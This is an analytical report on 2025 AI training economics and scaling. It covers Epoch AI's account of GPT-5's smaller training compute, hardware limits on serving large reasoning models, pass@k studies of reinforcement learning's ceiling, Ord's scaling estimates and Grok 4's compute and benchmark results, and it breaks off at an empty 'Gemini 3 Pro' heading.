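OpenAI released GPT-5, a reasoning model, in August 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 was the first model in the GPT series to use less compute in its final training run than its predecessor. OpenAI probably still spent more on developing GPT-5 overall, because its compute budget for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

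Until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning training then made post-training compute far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling it had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pretraining.

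Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. The first two rows below are its illustration, with totals added. The last row adds the option that OpenAI did not publicly take.

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base, older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Smaller base, reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
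| Large base, reasoning training | $200 million | $2 million or more | $202 million or more |

The smaller reasoning model matches the large chat model for about a ninth of the price. A developer can spend the $180 million it saves on more reasoning training or more experiments, and so overtake the larger model. The dollar amounts are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. At the midpoints of the ranges for GPT-4.5's training, running 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. The tenfold saving is also rough and depends on the benchmark. It is plausible for mathematics, but o3-mini's 15% on SimpleQA shows that reasoning training does not replace the factual knowledge a large model picks up in pretraining.

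The last row shows a gap in the argument from returns. OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4.5's pretraining, and by these figures reasoning training would have added only about 1% to that cost. A larger model costs more per token to run, but even at five times the price, the final run would have added only about 5%.

Epoch AI's proposed explanation is the cost of experiments. A developer has to find out which problems, rewards and settings work before the final run, and each trial on a larger model takes more time and compute. Suppose this takes 50 trials, each as large as the final run. At $2 million each, they cost $100 million on the smaller model. If every token costs five times as much on the larger model, the same trials cost $500 million and probably take longer. OpenAI could have afforded that, but it would have had to give up other experiments. It would also have needed more high-quality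 training problems, which take time to write and collect.

Competition made delay risky for OpenAI. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at GPT-4.5's launch that the company was out of chips. Transformer reported You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run in line with the GPT series' earlier growth rate would have occupied around half of them for three months. Transformer's article does not independently confirm Epoch AI's account, because it draws heavily on Epoch AI's post and the article's author had copy-edited that post.

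Time pressure is a weaker explanation than it first appears. If GPT-4.5 finished pretraining in September 2024, OpenAI had the base model for about eleven months before it released GPT-5, which was enough time for some reasoning training, though perhaps not for the experiments needed to do it well. Epoch AI expected the preference for smaller base models to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

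### How sure the size of GPT-5 is

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size or training compute. Nesov showed that its speed and low price were weak evidence of a small model, though many people had drawn that conclusion. A model with one trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process a million input tokens. On Nvidia's newest chips, at $3.20 per chip-hour and 60% of peak speed, that costs about $0.60. OpenAI's discounted batch price for GPT-5 was $0.62. So if OpenAI had enough of the new chips, it could have sold a GPT-5 as large as GPT-4.5 at that price without losing money on input.

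Nesov still thought GPT-5 was probably smaller, because of its performance and the timing. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so OpenAI must have nearly finished it by early July. The new chips may have become available in large numbers only in late April, which would have left little time to train a very large model on them.

However, a smaller network can still take as much compute to train. Nesov described a possible GPT-5 with 250 billion active parameters and up to two trillion in total, trained on 300 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its pretraining would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the top of the range for GPT-4.5, though he considered that many tokens unlikely. Epoch AI's conclusion is more probable, but it is an inference about two models whose compute nobody outside OpenAI knows.

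### The hardware argument

Nesov's explanation was that OpenAI lacked the machines to run a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 efficiently. He first estimated the best size for a model trained on the largest systems of 2024. He assumed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, a mixture-of-experts design with one eighth of the parameters active, and 120 training tokens per active parameter. With N active parameters, compute is 6 × N × 120N, or 720N². Setting this equal to 5 × 10²⁶ gives about 830 billion active parameters and about seven trillion parameters in total.

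Seven trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 7 TB of memory. The table compares this with the memory in each scale-up domain (a group of closely linked chips).

| System | Memory | Systems needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 11 |
| Server with eight B200 chips | 1.44 TB | 5 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack with 72 chips | about 14 TB | 1, with half the memory free |

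Kahn reports outside estimates of four to five trillion parameters for GPT-4.5. Even four trillion would fill seven H100 servers, so the argument does not depend on the exact size.

To write each token, the chips read the model's weights from memory. Working on many answers at once spreads the cost of each read across them. But the memory must also hold a store of intermediate results for each unfinished answer, called a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, so long chains of thought take up a lot of memory. If the weights leave little room, the system can work on only a few answers at a time, and each one costs more. Developers can instead split the model across several servers, but then data has to travel between them over slower links for every token.

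Reasoning training has the same problem. R1-Zero's published curve covered about 8,000 training steps. Suppose each step has to wait for an answer of 50,000 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need just over eight minutes per step, or 46 days for all 8,000. At 20 tokens a second, the same training would take 231 days. These speeds are invented, and developers can shorten the wait by letting steps overlap, but slow generation still limits how many steps fit into a few months.

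### The objection from DeepSeek-V3

A commenter objected that developers did not need to fit a model in one scale-up domain. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes serving the model on at least 320 chips in 40 eight-chip servers. If each chip had 80 GB of memory, together they had 25.6 TB, more than three times what the weights of a seven-trillion-parameter model would need. DeepSeek also sold access to V3 cheaply, so its engineers had evidently made the links between servers work well enough.

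This rules out a strict version of the hardware argument, in which a model larger than one domain cannot run at a reasonable cost. It is less clear how well DeepSeek's solution would work for Nesov's hypothetical model. V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Nesov's model is about ten times larger in total and uses about 22 times as many parameters per token. It would probably have to move more data between servers for each token, and its caches would be larger. DeepSeek also designed V3 for this kind of deployment, while OpenAI may have designed GPT-4.5 for the new racks.

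OpenAI served GPT-4.5, a very large model, on the hardware it had, though slowly and at a high price. Nesov has suggested elsewhere that a model too large for an efficient system might cost about three times as much to serve. That increase would be a serious obstacle for the main model in ChatGPT, but a much smaller one for a research run or a restricted product like o1-pro, which OpenAI already sold to subscribers at $200 a month. The hardware argument therefore better explains why OpenAI did not make a reasoning GPT-4.5 its flagship than why no version appeared at all.

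### When very large reasoning models would become practical

The argument led to a dated forecast. As the new systems arrived, very large models would become affordable both to train with reinforcement learning and to serve. Different developers would reach that point at different times, because Google uses its own TPU chips, Anthropic had access to Amazon's Trainium chips and to TPUs, and OpenAI and xAI depended on Nvidia. By the end of 2025 Nesov's estimates were as follows:

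| Developer | System | Memory per scale-up domain | When practical as a flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trillium TPU | 8 TB | Late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | Late 2025 |
| xAI | GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 14 to 20 TB | Early 2026 |
| OpenAI | GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 14 to 20 TB | Mid to late 2026 |

He put xAI ahead of OpenAI because it had fewer users and so needed fewer racks. He thought OpenAI might release a very large model sooner, but would have to restrict it through high prices or usage limits. He expected Google and Anthropic to increase model size again around the end of 2026, to tens of trillions of parameters, using Google's next TPU system, which would have 50 TB or more of memory per domain.

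The dates for Google and Anthropic were less of a prediction than the others, since Nesov gave them after both companies had released models that he believed to be this large. In the first half of 2025 he had expected a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 within weeks or months, which was too optimistic. His later dates allow for installing enough racks to serve a large user base, which often happens a year or more after the first racks arrive.

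### The sceptical reading

Sceptics drew the simpler conclusion that reasoning training would not have produced a sharp jump in GPT-4.5's capability. OpenAI had finished its most expensive pretraining run and had a method that greatly improved smaller models. If combining the two would have produced such a jump, they argued, OpenAI had a strong reason to do it, even for a small number of customers, yet it withdrew the model from developers within months. On this view, OpenAI may have tried the combination and found the gain too small for the cost.

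They made a similar point about the chat model. If OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 its best post-training, then roughly ten times the compute improved the model rather little. If it did not, the neglect suggests that OpenAI had a low opinion of its largest model. In April 2025 Burkov, a machine learning writer quoted by Willison (2025), went further, arguing that GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 had shown that, without reasoning training, increasing a model's size "no longer provides benefits". OpenAI's scores contradict that for GPT-4.5, which scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 24 points higher on SimpleQA.

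More careful sceptics accept that larger models still predict text better, in line with scaling laws, but doubt that the improvement is worth much in practice. GPT-4 had made many existing benchmarks too easy, while GPT-4.5 made only partial progress on newer ones. Defenders answered that OpenAI could believe in larger models and still spend its next dollar on reasoning training for a smaller one, because that would bring a larger improvement for the same money. Transformer quotes a similar argument from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and would be worth scaling again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

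OpenAI's choice is good evidence that a reasoning GPT-4.5 was not worth its cost as a mass product on 2025 hardware. It is much weaker evidence of how capable such a model would have been. A company that expected a large jump in capability might still have waited for cheaper hardware, though it would have had a strong incentive to train the model for its own researchers. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had done so.

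## April to October 2025: how much reinforcement learning adds, and how far it can be scaled

No reasoning version of GPT-4.5 was public, so the best evidence on how a base model limits reasoning training came from much smaller models that anyone could download and train. Experiments on these models in 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Other researchers estimated how much of the gain came from longer thinking, and how soon further increases in reasoning training would become expensive.

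### The pass@k experiment

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They gave models from before and after training up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained model should stay ahead at any number of attempts if training teaches new abilities, but the base model should catch up if training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

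For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning and released. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Yue and colleagues ran both versions on six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt and the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics with images, starting with models already trained to follow instructions.

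To estimate pass@k for a problem, they collected n answers, of which c were correct. The chance that k answers picked at random from that collection include at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on the programming and image problems.

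The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt success almost tripled, while the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five points.

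A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% but lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues suggest that this happens because the base model guides the search for solutions. There are so many possible sequences of tokens that an attempt very different from what the base model typically writes is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Reinforcement learning therefore makes solutions that the base model already writes more likely. Programs that learned Go through reinforcement learning kept discovering new strategies, but they had far fewer possible moves to explore.

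On this account, reasoning training can bring a model's first-attempt score closer to the score the base model gets when allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem, but not above it. A larger base model that occasionally solves harder problems would raise that limit, and the same training could then make it solve those problems reliably.

However, the trained models were still far below the ceiling set by the base model's score with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with each one scored more than 40 points below that ceiling on their first attempt. Better training methods could therefore bring large gains without a larger base model.

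### The dispute over the ceiling

Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, but other researchers disputed their interpretation. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning and also reduces lucky guesses. A base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

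Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the successful answers to the hardest questions. The base model had solved seven AIME problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one valid solution for five of the other six. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program must pass every test. Guessing probably inflated the base models' scores on some benchmarks, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

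Their own results also contain exceptions. On the 821 test problems, one of the six algorithms scored 69.7% at 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six beat the base model. Each lead is only a few problems, so it may be due to chance. In a sample of about 50 problems, the trained programming model solved one that its base model had not. Training on this scale clearly did not add much coverage, but the results do not show a strict limit.

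A larger uncertainty is whether the pattern holds for frontier models, because these were small models with short training runs, while developers such as OpenAI used far more compute and a wider range of problems. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's score at 128 attempts improved but remained below the base model's. They left open whether further scaling could raise it above the base model's score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned sequence, called a curriculum.

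One sceptic asked whether a base model could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad given enough attempts. In principle it could, since even random typing would eventually produce the proofs. But if a base model needs a trillion attempts, calling the solution "already present" doesn't tell us much about what training added. A base model's ceiling is informative only at numbers of attempts that a developer could afford.

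Reinforcement learning would be very valuable even under a strict ceiling. Someone who cannot check the answers gets little benefit from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. Training that raises this to four times in five makes the model usable.

### Nesov's estimate for o1 and o3

Nesov used the pass@k result to reconsider the gain from o1 to o3. He started from a comparison in which o1 needed 200 times as many attempts as o3 to do about as well (10,000 versus 50). He then assumed that each reasoning model and its own base model would score equally at around 200 attempts.

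Beyond that crossover, a base model gains more from extra attempts than its trained version does. From Yue and colleagues' curves, Nesov estimated that o1's base model might need about 400 attempts to match o1 with 10,000. Below the crossover, the base model does worse with the same number of attempts, so o3's base model might need about 100 attempts to match o3 with 50.

| | Attempts by the reasoning model | Equivalent attempts by its base model |
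|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10,000 | about 400 |
| o3 | 50 | about 100 |
| Ratio | 200 | about 4 |

Nesov thought a fourfold difference between the base models was plausible if o1 was built on GPT-4o and o3 on GPT-4.1. He also suggested that OpenAI might have distilled a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 into o3, which could have had an even larger effect.

The estimate shows how a modest improvement in the base model could look like a large one in the finished model. But Nesov presented it as a hypothetical. He guessed the crossover point and took the shape of the curves from much smaller models. He also used the same crossover point for both models, although OpenAI had given o3 about ten times as much reasoning training as o1, which could have moved that point. And if GPT-4.1 was o3's base, the improvement need not have come from size, since OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 more cheaply than GPT-4o.

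### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the share of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had already compared the two methods directly on a larger model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

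In one version, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. In the other, it fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table's last column shows R1-Zero, which started from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 base. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

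| | Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion base | Distillation from R1 into a 32-billion model | Reinforcement learning on the DeepSeek-V3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 50.0% |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to reason much better than it did through reinforcement learning. The small base model limited which solutions it could discover during that training, but it could learn many others from R1's outputs.

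This gives developers a reason to build a large model even if it is too expensive to sell. They can use it to find solutions, then train a cheaper model on those solutions.

The first and last columns are more informative about base size, because DeepSeek trained both models with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The larger base finished 31 points higher on AIME and 21 points higher on GPQA. But different companies trained the two bases on different data. DeepSeek-V3 also needs much more memory than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but not much more computation per token, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek gives no AIME score for the Qwen model before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether the larger base gained more from that training or started higher.

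DeepSeek's early failures suggest that a base model can be too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning. Training brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

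DeepSeek later applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Apparently, a base model that is already strong in a subject can benefit at a size where a general model does not. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger bases and more reinforcement learning, but its experiments cover only the lower end of that range.

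### Training or longer thinking

Neither experiment shows how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from its new weights and how much from writing longer answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the two by expressing each gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

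Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training improved performance on GPQA by as much as using about nine times the training compute would have. Their estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. They estimate that reasoning training itself added less than 20% to training compute. On about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, it brought essentially no improvement.

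To estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking, they used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that Anthropic had made it by applying reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain would therefore split into a factor of about three from training and a factor of about three from longer thinking.

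But Ho and Berg note that even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so their estimate of the effect of training includes some of the effect of longer reasoning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, corrected for this in October 2025. Using the same data, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. He extended the trend line to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shorter answers and measured how far below the line that model scored. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

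| | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The exact shares depend on fitting a straight line to scores that can range only from 0% to 100%. Ord acknowledged that an S-shaped curve would probably fit the AIME results better, but found that longer thinking still accounted for most of the gain.

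His split is useful for estimating what a reasoning model costs to run, but it does not mean that the base model could have made most of the improvement just by writing more. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. Separate attempts can't build on each other. A model has to learn to check its work and change course before a long chain of thought is worth the extra compute. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning is what made the longer chains productive.

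The effect of longer thinking is also hard to separate from the effect of training while a model is being trained. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. Longer thinking contributed to the gain in accuracy, as did training that taught the model to use the extra tokens.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

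In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord next examined how much a model that already has some reasoning training gains from more of it. He compared the two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for thinking raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

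OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this estimate. It shows AIME scores rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, so a tenfold increase in reasoning training reduced token use by about two thirds.

To bring pretraining into the comparison, he used two earlier estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more thinking. Since 100 times more pretraining is also roughly one GPT generation, he could express the gain from such a step in all three forms:

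| Gain | Pretraining | Thinking time compute | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One full GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The second row is much less certain than the first. One of the two estimates behind it comes from board games, and the step from thinking to reinforcement learning relies mainly on AIME. OpenAI's curves describe only the training it ran, and better problems or graders could produce a larger gain from the same compute.

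Ord argued that scaling reinforcement learning had still been cheap because developers started with so little of it. If it cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3, the tenfold increase would have raised total training cost by only about 9%. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

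### How soon the cheap gains would run out

OpenAI increased the compute it used for reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released about four months apart. Epoch AI had estimated earlier in 2025 that if this growth continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest complete training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

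Developers had disclosed little about how much compute they used for reasoning training. Epoch AI's best evidence was R1, whose reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much. If compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that level in about 7 to 11 months. o3's reasoning training had probably used more compute than R1's, so growth from o3 would reach that level sooner.

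If performance follows the logarithm of compute, slowing from tenfold growth every four months to fourfold growth a year would cut the annual gain from additional reasoning compute by about four fifths. Tenfold growth every four months multiplies compute by a thousand in a year, which is three orders of magnitude, while fourfold growth adds only about 0.6 of an order of magnitude.

Developers were constrained by compute, and Epoch AI warned that they might also run short of suitable problems. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that these problems are demanding to produce, since each must be hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it always fails. Developers were hiring people with science doctorates to write them. Training on long tasks is slower, because the model may work for hours before it receives a single reward.

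However, reaching the compute limit would not necessarily stop progress. Epoch AI noted that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the improvement so far, and both could keep improving after compute growth slowed.

### The case for returning to larger bases

Ord's figures imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model slightly more than doubling its pretraining compute does. Which is the better use of compute therefore depends on how much a developer already devotes to each. The table compares the compute needed to get the same improvement either way. It excludes the extra compute needed to run reinforcement learning on a larger model.

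| Current spending on reinforcement learning | Total training cost after ten times more reinforcement learning | Total training cost after an equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times | 1.6 times |

In the first case, a developer should keep the same base model and do more reasoning training. In the second, using a larger base is much cheaper. Epoch AI had seen more value in additional post-training than Ord did, but it too expected the preference for small bases to be temporary. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues described was a separate reason to invest in the base.

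Ord himself did not expect pretraining to take over. He thought its growth had stalled, citing reports that developers had gained little from models much larger than GPT-4. He expected that most future progress would have to come from longer thinking. A commenter on his essay replied that returns to pretraining had not fallen much, because GPT-4.5 had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. Ord answered that GPT-4.5 had still improved less than he had expected, whereas GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 so much that researchers needed new benchmarks.

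Another commenter cited Nesov's estimate that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to settle the matter. Its training system may have been only about three times as powerful as those used for some of the models people compared it with. Nesov expected the systems of 2028 to 2030 to provide 120 to 250 times as much compute as the one that trained GPT-4.5. A disappointing result from a threefold increase is weak evidence about an increase that large.

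The cost comparison also assumes that Ord's exchange rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning is fixed. He derived it from OpenAI models whose base models were probably similar in size. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a larger base model more, scaling both stages together becomes more worthwhile, and the finished model could exceed what either trend predicts.

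## July to November 2025: Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

In the second half of 2025, xAI, Google and Anthropic each released a reasoning model that outsiders believed had a much larger base than GPT-4. None of the three scored clearly above the existing trend. Grok 4 was the closest test of the forecast because xAI had already released its probable base as a chat model, Grok 3, and had said roughly how much reasoning training it added.

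### How xAI made Grok 4

According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company scaled up pretraining for Grok 3 and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. It ran the reasoning training "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times its previous compute. It also made the training six times more efficient and expanded its checkable problems from mostly mathematics and code to many other fields. Research & Development World reported that, at the launch, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model, and Musk spoke of "100 times more training than Grok 2".

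The announcement does not name Grok 4's base model, but xAI charged the same price per token for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Musk said in November that both were based on a model with three trillion parameters. The article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives a figure of 1.7 trillion and notes that xAI did not disclose its training methods or the details of the architecture.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of GPT-4 and the earlier Grok models, and its later table adds Grok 4 and GPT-5, both marked "speculative":

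| | Estimated training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 |

Musk's factor of 100 does not match these figures, which put Grok 4 at about 17 times Grok 2. He may have combined the growth in pretraining from Grok 2 to Grok 3 with the growth in reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

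The small step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 also seems to contradict xAI's claim that it ran reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. Nesov thought xAI probably meant chip time. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating long answers, which leaves their arithmetic units underused. If xAI used as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but each hour delivered a fifth as many operations, reinforcement learning would add about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would bring the total to 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

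Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4's entire training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements. With that caveat, Grok 4 was the largest known training run of its time. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) described it that way in September, when it asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

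### Grok 4's scores

Grok 4 did best on hard questions with short answers. xAI reported 50.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents in parallel and can use tools. That was the first score above 50%, but it overstates the underlying model's improvement. In October, Bengio and colleagues still put the best score on the exam at about 25%.

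On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double the 8.6% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. ARC Prize's president said the organization had confirmed the results on puzzles that xAI had never seen, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Grok 4 still led after GPT-5 was released in August. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per puzzle, while Grok 4 cost $2 to $4.

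Grok 4 was ordinary on long software tasks. METR (2026) lists its 50% time horizon as 109 minutes, compared with 94 for o3 and 138 for GPT-5 on the same tasks. Grok 4 was released 84 days after o3. Growth from o3's 94 minutes at METR's fastest trend on those tasks, a doubling every 109 days since 2024, would have reached about 160 minutes by then. The slower trend since 2019 would have given about 127. Grok 4's estimate is below both, though its interval of 48 to 235 minutes includes them.

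Grok 4 also did not set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI scores it at 146.9, just below o3 at 147.1 and o3-pro at 147.5. A straight line through the five record-setting reasoning models before Grok 4 reaches about 149.4 on its release date, so Grok 4, the model with the most training compute, scored about 2.5 points below the trend.

### Why Grok 4 set no record

Grok 3, a chat model, and Grok 4, a reasoning model, were probably built on the same large base. Both have scores, whereas there were never any for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base. The table compares the two Grok models with two pairs built on smaller bases. The scores are from the ECI, and the compute figures are estimates for the chat models.

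| Chat model and reasoning model | Training compute of the chat model | Chat score | Reasoning score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 129.4 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 139.1 | 146.9 | 7.8 |

The values in the last column don't increase down the table, even though Grok 4 probably had over 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute as R1. They should increase if reasoning training does much more for larger base models.

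The comparison is rough because each score is uncertain by a few points and chat models can improve without a change of base. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 kept the same base and scored 137.1, four points more than the original. R1's gain over that version would be only 2.6 points. xAI may likewise have put some of what it learned from reasoning training into the Grok 3 chat model, in which case 7.8 understates the gain.

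Training on a narrow range of problems could explain part of the disappointment. Grok 4 excelled at puzzles and exam questions but was weaker at the long software tasks in METR's suite, as one would expect if xAI had trained it mainly on problems with short, checkable answers. Narrow training explains the ECI score less well, because the index leans towards mathematics and programming.

A weaker training method at xAI would explain more of the evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model released almost three months before Grok 4, scored 146.4, only half a point lower. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150.0 with about an eighth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimates. The servers xAI trained on also had too little memory for a three-trillion-parameter model, which would have slowed its reinforcement learning.

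It's also possible that a larger base adds little. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a weakness in xAI's method, because nobody had applied that method to a smaller base or OpenAI's method to a base as large as Grok 3's. But if OpenAI's better methods could outweigh an eightfold difference in compute, the larger base's advantage was not overwhelming.

### Gemini 3 Pro

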